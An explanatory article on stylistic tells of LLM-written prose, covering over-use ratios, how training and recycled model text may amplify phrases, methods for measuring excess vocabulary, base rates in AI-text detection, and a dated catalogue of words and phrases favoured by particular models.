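# Stylistic tells of LLM-written prose, and how phrases pass through training data and recur in model output

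## What a tell is, and the five claims behind the feedback loop

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use certain words, sentence patterns and punctuation marks far more often than people do. Readers call these habits tells. Much of the early research on them looked at scientific abstracts, where words such as "delve" and "intricate" suddenly became more common after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A popular explanation is that stock phrases from news and magazine writing fill the text models learn from, and models reproduce them. On this account, the phrases then spread across the web in machine-written pages, and later models learn from those pages and use the phrases even more often.

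The following lines, composed for illustration, pack several tells into a small space. Bold type marks them.

> Local news **isn't just** a source of information**—it's** a lifeline. This article **delves** into the **intricate** ties between newspapers and their readers, and **underscores** the need for a **nuanced** approach.

The first sentence is a corrective framing, which denies one description to assert another. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*, Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, gave a very similar sentence as typical of ChatGPT: "AI in journalism isn't just a tool, it's a revolution." The long dash in the middle is a punctuation tell. The bold words in the second sentence are vocabulary tells, and *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) discusses all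 four.

People wrote every one of these phrases first. Corrective framing is a form of what Aristotle called antithesis, and Dead Language Society's *Why ChatGPT writes like that* finds it in the Gospel of Matthew and in John F. Kennedy's "Ask not what your country can do for you". Emily Dickinson filled her poems with dashes. Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a catalogue of signs of machine writing, and they warn that human writing can show the same signs because models learned from human writing, including that of Wikipedia editors. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) reproduces the warning.

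A tell is therefore a difference in rate. It is a word, phrase, sentence pattern or punctuation habit that a model uses markedly more often than people do in comparable text, and its strength is the over-use ratio:

over-use ratio = occurrences per million words of model text ÷ occurrences per million words of comparable human text

Suppose a model uses a word 40 times per million words, and people writing on the same subjects use it twice. The ratio is 20, which makes the word a strong tell. Yet the word would appear in only about one in 50 of the model's 500-word texts, and in about one in 1,000 human texts of that length. A word that clearly distinguishes large collections may therefore be of little use in judging a single page. Choosing comparable texts matters as much as counting words. Researchers use a matched corpus, in which people and models cover the same topics in the same genre,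 so that they can attribute differences in wording to the writer.

### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in a text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 to 200,000 of them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". In *From Tokens To Agents*, a guide for researchers outside computer science, Barolo (2026) gives an example with probabilities. After "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

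The software usually picks each token by a weighted draw, and a setting called temperature changes the weights. At temperature τ, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. In Barolo's example, "participants" starts out 1.33 times as likely as "women" (8 to 6). That ratio grows to 1.78 at τ = 0.5 and shrinks to about 1.15 at τ = 2. Many systems also drop the least likely tokens before the draw. Either step can make an already likely phrase appear more often than the rate the model learned, without changing the model. Juzek and Ward therefore keep such settings on their list of possible causes of over-use.

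A language model cannot take back a token once it has added it. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on corrective framing that takes its title from the Greek name for self-correction in speech, gives this as part of its explanation, because a human writer deletes the first attempt and prints only the second, while a model leaves both on the page. The argument has less force for newer reasoning models, which generate working text before the final answer and could make their corrections there. It also doesn't explain why models lean towards correction in the first place, which requires looking at training.

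### How training forms the habits

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing power. The training program gives the model real text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program checks them against the token that actually follows. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token, so it is 2.53 for a probability of 8% and 1.83 for 16%. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often tokens follow one another in the data. So pre-training pushes a model towards copying the habits of its training text about as often as they occur there.

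The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the line "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms", it may continue with four more exam questions, since documents that contain such a line often contain more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the training text is now example answers. Human annotators wrote about 13,000 of them for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Barolo. Developers now often use millions, many of them written by models. Answers written by an older model carry its phrasing into the new model's training data.

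In preference training, annotators rank several answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, the reward. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a constraint that limits how far it can move from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model directly from the rankings, without a reward model. Some developers use another model instead of people to rank the answers.

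This stage draws suspicion because it can turn a slight preference among raters into a pronounced habit in the model. In the usual formulation, the ideal outcome multiplies each answer's earlier probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the constraint. If two answers were equally likely before training, one scores 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1, the trained model is e², or about 7, times as likely to produce the higher-scoring one. The reward also goes to the whole answer, so a phrase can become more common merely because it often appears in answers that raters liked for other reasons.

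Developers may add another kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, groups it with fine-tuning and human feedback under "post-training". A finished model is one that has been through post-training.

Some companies publish both a base model and its finished version, and comparing the two can help show when a tell arose. If the base model uses a phrase about as often as people do and the finished one uses it ten times as often, the excess arose after pre-training. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, made this kind of comparison by having two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same half-finished abstracts. The comparison can't by itself show which part of the later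 training caused an excess, because the two versions differ in several ways, including training to follow instructions and training on preferences.

### What a training corpus holds

Most developers disclose little about their data. OpenAI lists its sources as publicly available web content, material from third-party partners, and material that users, trainers and its own researchers provide or generate. It says it does not intentionally collect from sources behind paywalls, which would exclude a good deal of newspaper writing unless a partner supplies it. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* puts the quantity at trillions of tokens and gives no breakdown by genre.

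For a fuller picture one has to turn to open models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI and released the training data along with them. The main pre-training mixture comes to 5.93 trillion tokens:

| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% |
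| Program code | 6.89% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 2.56% |
| Scientific papers in LaTeX format | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% |

Journalism does not have its own row. News articles are among the web pages, which the Olmo team sorted into 24 topics, such as politics, but not by format. The whole corpus is open to inspection, but someone would still have to measure how much of it is journalism.

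A source's raw share of the training data also doesn't determine how much it counts. The Olmo team scored web pages for quality, discarded low scorers and repeated the best up to seven times. It trained the scoring program using sets of instructions with answers, explanations from an online forum, and chatbot conversations as examples of quality. A news article would have scored well only to the extent that it resembled that material. A developer using different examples could favour newspapers heavily.

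A base model may also have been trained on machine-written text already. After the main run, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens in a stage they call midtraining, and more than half of that mixture came from sources they label synthetic. The stage is small beside the main run's 5.93 trillion tokens, but it comes late and targets particular skills. Such a base model is an imperfect stand-in for a model trained only on human prose.

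### The five claims

The popular story runs together five claims, each of which can be true or false whatever the others turn out to be:

1. The phrase is common in journalism.
2. Journalism has a large or favoured place in the training data.
3. The model uses the phrase more than its training data does.
4. Model output carrying the phrase gets into the text that later models learn from.
5. This makes later models use the phrase more.

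Claims 1 and 2 together form the core of the journalism hypothesis. The presence of journalism in the training data is easy to grant. An article in the Columbia Journalism Review states that many models learned from the work of news organisations, and few people would expect a web crawl to miss it. But this doesn't show that journalism makes up a large or favoured share of the data, and the same phrases could also have come from other genres. For corrective framing, *Artificial Epanorthosis* points to advertising copy, motivational posts and landing pages (web pages that companies build to win customers).

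Claim 3 is hard to reconcile with the first two. If a phrase were frequent in model output only because it is common in newspapers and newspapers make up much of the training data, the model would use it at the same rate as its data, and claim 3 would be false. Juzek and Ward point out in their 2024 paper that a word can be overused compared with human-written abstracts and still be no more frequent than in the model's training text. This could happen if a chatbot wrote about science in the vocabulary of a magazine feature. If claim 3 is true, something after or besides the training data has made the phrase more frequent, and journalism can at most explain where it began.

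There are two routes for claim 4. In the public route, people post chatbot output on the web and crawlers collect it. In the internal route, a company's developers use model-written answers for fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an internal loop in which a reward for playful style favoured the word "goblin" and answers containing it went back into training. Evidence for the internal route is not evidence for the public one, and neither route has to involve journalism.

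The size of any effect under claim 5 depends on quantities that the popular story leaves out. Let h be the rate of a phrase in human text, r its rate in model-written text, s the share of model-written text in the training data, and a the factor by which training and sampling multiply whatever rate the data contain. The next model's rate is then

a × [(1 − s)h + s r].

If a phrase has an over-use ratio of 10, then a = 10 and r = 10h. If model text makes up 1% of the new training data, the next model's rate rises from 10h to 10.9h. At 5% it rises to 14.5h. If a is 1 in every generation, which would make claim 3 false, the rate stays at h however much model text the training data contains. This sketch assumes that a model responds in proportion to the rate in its data, which still has to be tested to support claim 5. Developers can also lower s by filtering, or change a with the next round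 of preference training.

The word "delve" illustrates what evidence each claim would need. To test claim 1, a researcher would count the word in news text from before late 2022 and in other genres from the same years. One of the collections that Juzek and Ward searched for their 2024 paper consists mostly of news text and transcriptions. Claim 2 would need a breakdown of the training corpus by genre, with repeated documents included, but no count of "delve". To test claim 3, a researcher would compare how often "delve" appears in a model's output and in training text of the same kind. Comparing a base model with its finished version can then help show where any excess arose.

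To support claim 4, a researcher would have to show that models wrote the web pages where "delve" became more common and that those pages survived filtering into a later corpus. A rise in the word's use would not be enough, because people who read chatbot prose may pick it up themselves, a possibility that the Reuters Institute's experts raise about podcasts. Testing claim 5 requires two models trained identically, except that the data for one include the recycled text. Successive versions of ChatGPT don't meet this requirement, because OpenAI changes far more than the share of recycled text between versions.

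## Measuring whether a phrase is over-used

Anyone who wants to explain a tell must first show that it is one. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect human text from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Later text may include machine writing.
2. Have a model write on the same topics, in the same genre and at about the same length.
3. Count the phrase in both collections. Record the total number of words and the number of documents that contain the phrase.
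4. Divide the model's rate by the human rate to get the over-use ratio.
5. Check whether chance could have produced a difference that large.

### Counting and dividing

The ratio compares rates because two collections rarely have the same length. Suppose a phrase occurs 90 times in 3 million words of model text and 10 times in 2 million words of human text. The rates are 30 and 5 per million words, so the ratio is 6, although the raw count is nine times as high in the model text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that the phrase "one of the most" occurs 2,787 times in its large collection of model text and 870 times in the human one. If the two are equally long, the ratio is 3.2.

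Division breaks down when the phrase never occurs in the human text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, got round this by adding one to each count. They calculated the share of documents containing a word as

(a + 1) ÷ (b + 1),

where a is the number of documents with the word and b the number of all documents. If a phrase turns up in 12 of 10,000 model articles and in none of 10,000 human ones, the adjusted ratio is 13. That figure is shaky. Finding nothing in 10,000 articles is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 (the usual 95% limit), which would put the ratio nearer 4. Only more human text can settle the matter.

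Another option is to exclude very rare words. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) plots only words that people used more than once per million words. But such a cut-off can remove a phrase that people almost never write, and that phrase might be the best tell of all.

Their results also show why a researcher should count documents as well as occurrences. Llama 3 8B, a small base model from Meta, used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in a single document. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and the word appeared in 23% of the model's texts. A long text has more chances to contain any given phrase, so document counts are comparable only between texts of similar length.

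### Testing for chance

Writers repeat themselves, so twenty uses of a word in one article are weaker evidence of over-use than one use in each of twenty articles. A test that treats every word as a separate observation will exaggerate the certainty of the result. Reinhart and colleagues paired each model's text with a person's text on the same subject and compared them using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test ranks the pairs by the size of the difference in rate, then adds up the ranks separately for pairs where the model's rate was higher and pairs where it was lower. If the differences were due only to chance, the two sums would be about equal.

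Searching for tells usually means testing many phrases at once, and some will pass a significance test by chance. With 1,000 phrases and the customary 5% threshold, about 50 would pass even if models wrote exactly like people. Reinhart and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, so for 1,000 tests it becomes 0.005%. The highest ratio in a long list is also probably partly due to chance and will tend to shrink in fresh text, so it helps to measure again in a second collection. In a very large collection, even a ratio of 1.05 can pass the test and still be too small to matter.

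Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, measured how much the second part of a human text differs in style from the first, and used that as the baseline for judging differences between human and model writing. In their English collection, the second parts were on average less conversational and more informational than the first. A researcher who compared model endings with human openings would have wrongly attributed that shift to the model.

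### Three ways to build the comparison

One way to match topics is to briefly summarize each human article and have a model write a full article from the summary. The model gets the facts with little of the original wording, and the task resembles what people ask of chatbots. But some of the original phrasing can remain in the summary, and a summary written by a model may already contain tells. The result also depends on the instructions and the model. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) cites two earlier studies that used word frequencies from prompted model output to estimate what share of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 involved a model. The estimates were 35% and 18%.

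Reinhart and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3 continue human texts. They took 12,000 English texts from academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and television and film scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of roughly 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the output with the second passage. After they removed every text for which at least one model had refused or given an unusable answer, 8,290 remained.

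GPT-4o used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate, "intricate" at 119 times and "underscore" at 107 times. The model also used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "development") 2.1 times as often. It used passives that name no agent about half as often. On most features, the Llama base models were much closer to human rates than the versions with further training.

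Each human text in this design serves as its own control for topic, genre and author. The design also suits base models, since they only continue text. Its main drawback is that 500 words of human prose shift a model's style towards the author's, so the ratios may understate how much a chatbot overuses a phrase when it has no human text to continue. The instructions can also affect word counts. Llama 3 8B Instruct, the version of the small model trained to follow instructions, used "continuation" at 52 times the human rate because some outputs began by introducing the continuation of the text.

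A model might also recite the original text because it was in the training data. Milička and colleagues checked for this when they applied the design to 16 models, and found no continuation that reproduced its original exactly. Most of the models shifted texts towards informational prose, as in the earlier study, though some matched the human style closely. An over-use ratio therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, not to AI in general.

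The third design, excess vocabulary, needs no model at all. It borrows from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number that earlier years would have led one to expect. Kobak and colleagues applied the same reasoning to words. They collected 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and recorded which words each abstract contained. For 26,657 words that were common enough to measure, they projected the share of abstracts containing the word from 2021 and 2022 forward to 2024:

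expected share in 2024 = share in 2022 + 2 × (share in 2022 − share in 2021).

If a word's use had been declining, they held it at its 2022 level, which makes the estimate of any excess conservative. They left 2023 out of the projection because chatbots might already have affected word use that year.

They then compared the actual share with the expected one in two ways. The ratio highlights rare words. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. For common words, the difference is more revealing. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, and the share containing "crucial" was 3.7 points higher.

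A high ratio alone doesn't point to chatbots, since "zika" reached 40.4 in 2017. The excess words of 2024 were of a different kind. The researchers sorted all the excess words since 2013 into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "notably", without seeing which year each came from. Almost all the excess words of the pandemic years were content words. There were 454 excess words in 2024, compared with 190 at the pandemic's peak in 2021. Of the 454, 379 were style words, mostly verbs and adjectives.

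The differences also give a minimum for the share of abstracts that models helped write. If chatbots caused the whole excess of "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of abstracts. Grouping words raises this minimum. The share of abstracts with at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate group of ten common words, including "across", "additionally" and "insights", the difference was 13.4 points. Kobak and colleagues averaged the two and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, or about 200,000 papers a year. An earlier version of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), covered only the first half of 2024 and put the minimum at 10%.

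The true share was probably much higher. Let p be the expected share of texts containing a word, q the actual share, and s the share of texts that a model helped to write. Even if every one of those texts contained the word, q could be no larger than (1 − s)p + s. Rearranging gives

s ≥ (q − p) ÷ (1 − p).

Holzwarth and colleagues illustrate this with "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against an expected 33%. The difference is 17 points, but the minimum share of assisted abstracts is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%, because a third of them would have contained the word anyway. With a large enough group of words, nearly every assisted text contains at least one, and the minimum comes close to the true share. In simulated collections with known shares, their estimate was always within two percentage points of the true value.

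The method estimates that 31% of abstracts in open-access biomedical papers were assisted in 2024, and 68% in December 2025. The December estimate for whole papers is 89%. "Assisted" covers light editing as well as wholesale drafting. Longer texts offer more places to find a trace of assistance, which can raise the estimate considerably. For methods sections, the December estimate was 54% when the researchers used entire sections and 32% when they used random 255-word extracts.

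The 28 for "delves" is also not strictly an over-use ratio, because the 2024 abstracts mix assisted and unassisted writing. If a share s of abstracts is assisted and these contain the word R times as often as the rest, the ratio for the whole collection is (1 − s) + sR. If s is 31%, a ratio of 28 implies that R is about 88. This figure is rough because the 31% comes from a different set of abstracts, but it shows how much unassisted text can lower the measured ratio.

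Excess vocabulary is measured in published text, so it reflects the models and prompts people actually used. It can't separate one model from another, and it counts text by a person who has picked up "delve" from chatbots as chatbot-written. It also misses LLM-written text if the author has deleted the obvious words. Kobak and colleagues found minimum rates of LLM use of about 5% for Britain and Australia and 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan, but they note that native speakers may be better at removing such words.

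### How the measurement goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to use a baseline from another genre. Suppose a model writes magazine features and uses a phrase 60 times per million words. If the phrase appears 40 times per million words in human-written features and 4 times in news agency reports, the over-use ratio is 1.5 against the features and 15 against the reports. The second ratio is higher because it includes the difference between the two genres, so only the first isolates the difference between the model and human writers. Reinhart and colleagues observe that many of the words GPT-4o overuses would be unremarkable in fiction and stand out because the model also puts them into academic prose and news. Their classifiers, programs that sorted texts by grammatical features, also did much worse on scientific abstracts than on the genres they were trained on.

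A phrase can seem over-used because of an article's topic rather than its style. Model-written articles about health will use "patients" more often than human-written articles about sport, and a comparison over time will pick up the vocabulary of any new subject. Kobak and colleagues sorted words into topic and style without seeing the dates, which guards against classifying them to fit an expected result. According to Reinhart's reading list *LLM style*, Siler (2026) removed words tied to new topics, such as "mpox" and "deepfakes", in a study of 7.3 million journal articles.

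Publishing habits can also create false tells. Kobak and colleagues removed copyright lines and citation instructions from 286,744 abstracts, because the words in such a line appear to surge when a journal starts adding it. They also set aside "mitogenome", an excess word of 2016, because most of its uses came from a single journal.

Some words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. If a word's share of abstracts grew by 0.2 percentage points a year, from 1.0% in 2018 to 1.8% in 2022, that trend would put it at 2.4% in 2025. An actual figure of 2.6% would be 44% above the 2022 level but only 8% above the trend. A trend line fitted to too few years can also mislead. With only two years of data, for example, a chance jump in the second year carries into the projection. Holzwarth and colleagues fitted their trend lines to five years, 2018 to 2022, and warn that any such line becomes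 less reliable the further it extends.

This is partly because people avoid known tells. Mezeklieva (2026) recounts in *Machine Speech, Human Speech* that use of "delve" rose by more than 1,500% in scholarly databases between 2022 and 2024, then declined after researchers and online communities named it as a giveaway. "Significant", which attracted less attention, kept rising. A writer at McGill University describes giving up dashes, semicolons and groups of three for fear that a detector would flag them. A phrase may therefore become less common in published text because authors are editing more carefully, even if models use it as often as before. Comparing fresh model output with human text from before 2022 avoids this problem.

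The words that models favour also change from one generation to the next. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models favour "via" and "beyond" in paper titles, and that these words rose clearly above their predicted frequency only from 2025, so a word list from 2023 would miss them.

### What a tell proves about one text

To judge a single text, one also needs the prior, the probability that a model wrote it before anyone looks at the wording. Bayes' rule combines the two:

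odds after = odds before × (share of model texts with the pattern ÷ share of human texts with the pattern).

The odds are the probability that a model wrote the text divided by the probability that a person did. The fraction in brackets compares shares of documents, which is another reason to count documents.

Suppose, for illustration, that a pattern appears in 40% of model articles and 4% of human ones, so finding it multiplies the odds that a model wrote the article by 10. The table applies this to two sets of 10,000 articles, one with a 35% prior probability of model authorship and the other with 1%. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shares, with signs of AI authorship in roughly 35% of dated web pages published since ChatGPT's release and roughly 1% of pages on .edu and .gov sites.

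| | Prior of 35% | Prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Model articles | 3,500 | 100 |
| Model articles with the pattern | 1,400 | 40 |
| Human articles | 6,500 | 9,900 |
| Human articles with the pattern | 260 | 396 |
| Chance that a model wrote an article with the pattern | 84% | 9% |

The same pattern is good evidence in one setting and poor evidence in the other. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes a well-documented tendency to ignore the prior in such problems, and recommends using whole numbers, as in the table, instead of percentages. The prior should be based on texts like the one in question. For an article shown to date from 2015, the prior is practically zero, however many tells the article contains.

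The absence of the pattern is only weak evidence that a person wrote the article, because 60% of the model articles also lack it. It lowers a 35% prior probability that a model wrote the article to about 25%.

Several tells together are much stronger evidence than one, provided they are independent, meaning that among texts by the same kind of writer, one tell doesn't make another more likely. Each then multiplies the odds by its own factor. With a factor of 10 each, two tells raise a prior of 1% to 50%, and three raise it to 91%. Real tells often occur together, because a person who likes one rhetorical device tends to like others. Suppose 20% of the human articles with the first pattern also contain the second, instead of 4%, while the figure for model articles stays at 40%. The second pattern then only doubles the odds, and the two together raise the 1% prior to 17%. A researcher can check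 for this dependence by counting how often the patterns occur together in each half of a matched corpus.

Experienced readers seem to combine many signs at once. The blog post *People who never use AI are very bad at spotting AI-generated text* (2026) quotes the writer Malin Hay on an American experiment with nine people. The five who used chatbots almost daily together misjudged one text in 300, while the four who rarely or never used ChatGPT did about as well as chance. Reinhart and colleagues combined signs in software by training a classifier on 66 grammatical features. It mistook 4.2% of model-written texts for human ones and 9.8% of human texts for model-written ones. At those error rates, if 1% of the texts it checked were model-written, about ten of every eleven it flagged would still be human.

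*Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through a similar case in education. Of 10,000 essays, 100 come from a model, and a detector correctly flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 human essays, or 495, so only 16% of the flagged essays are machine-written. A teacher who trusts the "95% accurate" detector and ignores the prior would accuse about five honest students for every dishonest one. If half of all the essays came from a model, 95% of the essays the same detector flagged would be machine-written.

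Lower error rates help, but the risk of a false flag still grows over a student's career, as *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) points out. With a 1% error rate, a student who hands in 50 essays has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because some people's ordinary style resembles a model's. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) considers a case where 10% of students write so much like a model that no test could flag their work and the model's at rates more than five percentage points apart. A detector that catches 80% of model essays must then flag at least 75% of those students' own work, which means about 750 false accusations per 10,000 students. The 10% is an assumption, and the real figure would depend on the students and the assignment.

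Good detectors can have low error rates on particular kinds of text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays from before ChatGPT, so any flag was a false positive. Both detectors labelled very few of the essays as AI-written. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence. Anyone who relies on a tell can run the same check by searching for it in old texts of the same genre and counting how many contain it.

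A chatbot's own estimate can't replace this calculation. When readers suspected that a prize-winning story in the magazine *Granta* was machine-written, the magazine consulted Anthropic's Claude. In *Can AI spot AI-written stories?*, Kucharski then gave Claude ten stories by GPT-5.5 and ten of his own, and it classified all twenty correctly. But its stated probabilities clustered at 85% and 92%, which suggests that it classified each story first and then added a plausible number. Making no errors on ten human stories is also compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%. When he had GPT-5.5 improve his own ten stories, Claude strongly flagged five of them as AI-written, although he had supplied the plot and most of the ideas.

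Suspected AI use can cost a writer money even without proof. The University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* mentions a crime novelist who lost a book deal worth more than $2 million after his agents said they could no longer determine how his manuscript had been produced. Wikipedia's editors are more cautious. Their rule for deleting machine-written pages without discussion relies on the most objective signs, and Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* states that the other signs, including most habits of style, are not enough on their own.

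## The catalogue of tells, by type, model and date

Many of the best-known tells come from the ChatGPT of 2023 and 2024. Newer models have dropped some of them and acquired others. Two counts from 2026, one by a marketing company and one by a newspaper, cover recent models. For older models, Wikipedia's editors keep word lists that go back to 2023.

### Who compiled the lists

*AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. The models were versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They worked from summaries of the human articles, according to *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the research. Every model received the same prompt. As Franzen (2026) points out in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds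 more human*, the prompt did not ask them to imitate people or avoid known tells, so the results describe how the models write web articles by default.

Druck counted a word or short phrase as a tell if it was common enough to measure and a model used it at least twice as often as people did. Druck also counted frames, which are patterns with gaps of up to three words, such as "less like a _ and more like". The nine models had nearly 13,000 tells between them, and 65% were unique to one model family.

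Many of these tells may not help much in judging a single text, because a phrase with a ratio of two only about doubles the odds that a model wrote it. The published comparison of models includes only words and phrases that appear in at least 250 articles in one of the collections. But the human articles may contain such a word or phrase only once or twice, which makes very high ratios unstable.

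Gregory Druck is chief AI officer of Graphite, a search marketing company that helps clients appear in search results and chatbot answers. *'This Matters'* (Dellinger, 2026) advises readers to be skeptical of the findings for that reason. But anyone can download the articles and the list of tells and repeat the count. Graphite published an update, *AI Tells* (2026), on 1 October 2026, nine days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The update covers ten models and 9,974 topics.

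The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) is based on a smaller study. The newspaper gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and xAI's Grok machine-written summaries of its own articles and asked for full versions, without access to the web. The human and machine texts totalled 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. To avoid mistaking a peculiarity of its own style for a habit of the models, the newspaper also compared the machine texts with journalism from CNN, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and with excerpts from hit novels published between 1950 and 2022. The article appeared in July 2026 and names the chatbots but not their versions.

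Wikipedia's list of signs of AI writing comes from WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for machine-written text in the encyclopedia. In the 2025 version that FlowingData reproduces, they say they drew the patterns from many thousands of instances. The list is a good record of when a habit was in use because it includes dated examples from real edits. It is a weaker measure of how common each habit is, because editors are more likely to notice machine-written text that contains signs they already know. The guide is advice that Wikipedia's wider community has not reviewed.

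### Single words

In the table below, the ratios for "underscore" and "tapestry" are Reinhart and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o, and those for "dependable" and "steady" are Graphite's for Claude Opus 5.5. Kobak and colleagues' figure for "delves" compares the number of 2024 abstracts containing the word with the number they expected from earlier years. A dash means there is no figure.

| Word | Invented example | Over-use ratio | Models and dates |
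|---|---|---|---|
| delve | The exhibition delves into the history of the canal. | 28 (abstracts, 2024) | ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024 |
| tapestry | The market is a tapestry of sounds and smells. | 155 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2023 to 2024 |
| underscore | The repairs underscore the age of the bridge. | 107 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2023 to mid-2025; Grok still in 2026 |
| pivotal | The 1911 strike was a pivotal moment for the port. | – | GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 2023 to mid-2025 |
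| genuinely | The new timetable is genuinely useful. | – | Claude Opus 5, 2026 |
| quietly | The council has quietly changed its supplier. | – | Various models, from mid-2026 |
| dependable | Gravel is a dependable surface for a path. | 23 | Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026 |
| steady | The shop does a steady trade in winter. | 11 | Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026 |

Wikipedia's editors sort such words into four periods and name each after the OpenAI model of the time. The list for 2023 to mid-2024 has 19 entries, including "delve", "tapestry" and "meticulously". The next list has 12, and the one for mid-2025 to mid-2026 has only four: "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing". Of the 13 words on the latest list, which include "quietly", "practical" and "multifaceted", only "foster" appeared on an earlier one.

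The names of the periods can mislead, because a word on a period's list may come from any model in use at the time. For example, the latest period is called GPT-6, but "dependable" and "steady" on its list are also tells of Claude Opus 5.5.

The Economist also found that "delve" had gone and that "tapestries" had become rarer. It found long, abstract words such as "significant", "increasingly" and "consequences" instead, along with scientific terms such as "parameter" and "methodology". Words with Latinate endings and nominalisations such as "expansion" were more common than in human prose. All the chatbots had these habits, Gemini and Claude most of all. The preference for nominalisations is older than this vocabulary, since Reinhart and colleagues had already found GPT-4o using them at about twice the human rate.

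The newspaper lists "and" as the word models overuse most. This ranking is presumably based on the number of extra uses, since people write "and" so often that no model could use it 20 times as often as they do.

Overuse of a word does not extend to its synonyms, and Wikipedia's editors tell readers to take their lists literally. Context also matters, since "underscore" was a tell as a figurative verb but not as the name of a punctuation mark or a term for background music. Readers have complained about other words, such as "load-bearing" in "the load-bearing assumption in the budget", but establishing that these are tells would require counting them in a matched corpus.

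### Stock phrases

Stock phrases can be stronger evidence than single words, because people rarely produce the same sequence of words by chance. The phrases in this table come from the Graphite studies, except "a testament to", which is from Wikipedia's earliest list.

| Phrase | Invented example | Over-use ratio | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| a testament to | The bridge is a testament to the skill of its builders. | – | GPT-4, 2023 to mid-2024 |
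| this matters | The pump has its own circuit. This matters in a power cut. | 116 | Claude Opus 5.5, from September 2026 |
| why _ matters | Here is why drainage matters. | 92 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| looking ahead, the | Looking ahead, the club hopes to buy a pitch. | 40 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| adds another layer | The new permit adds another layer of paperwork. | 27 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| what comes next | Residents are waiting to hear what comes next. | 24 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
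| does not establish | The receipt does not establish who paid for lunch. | – | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |

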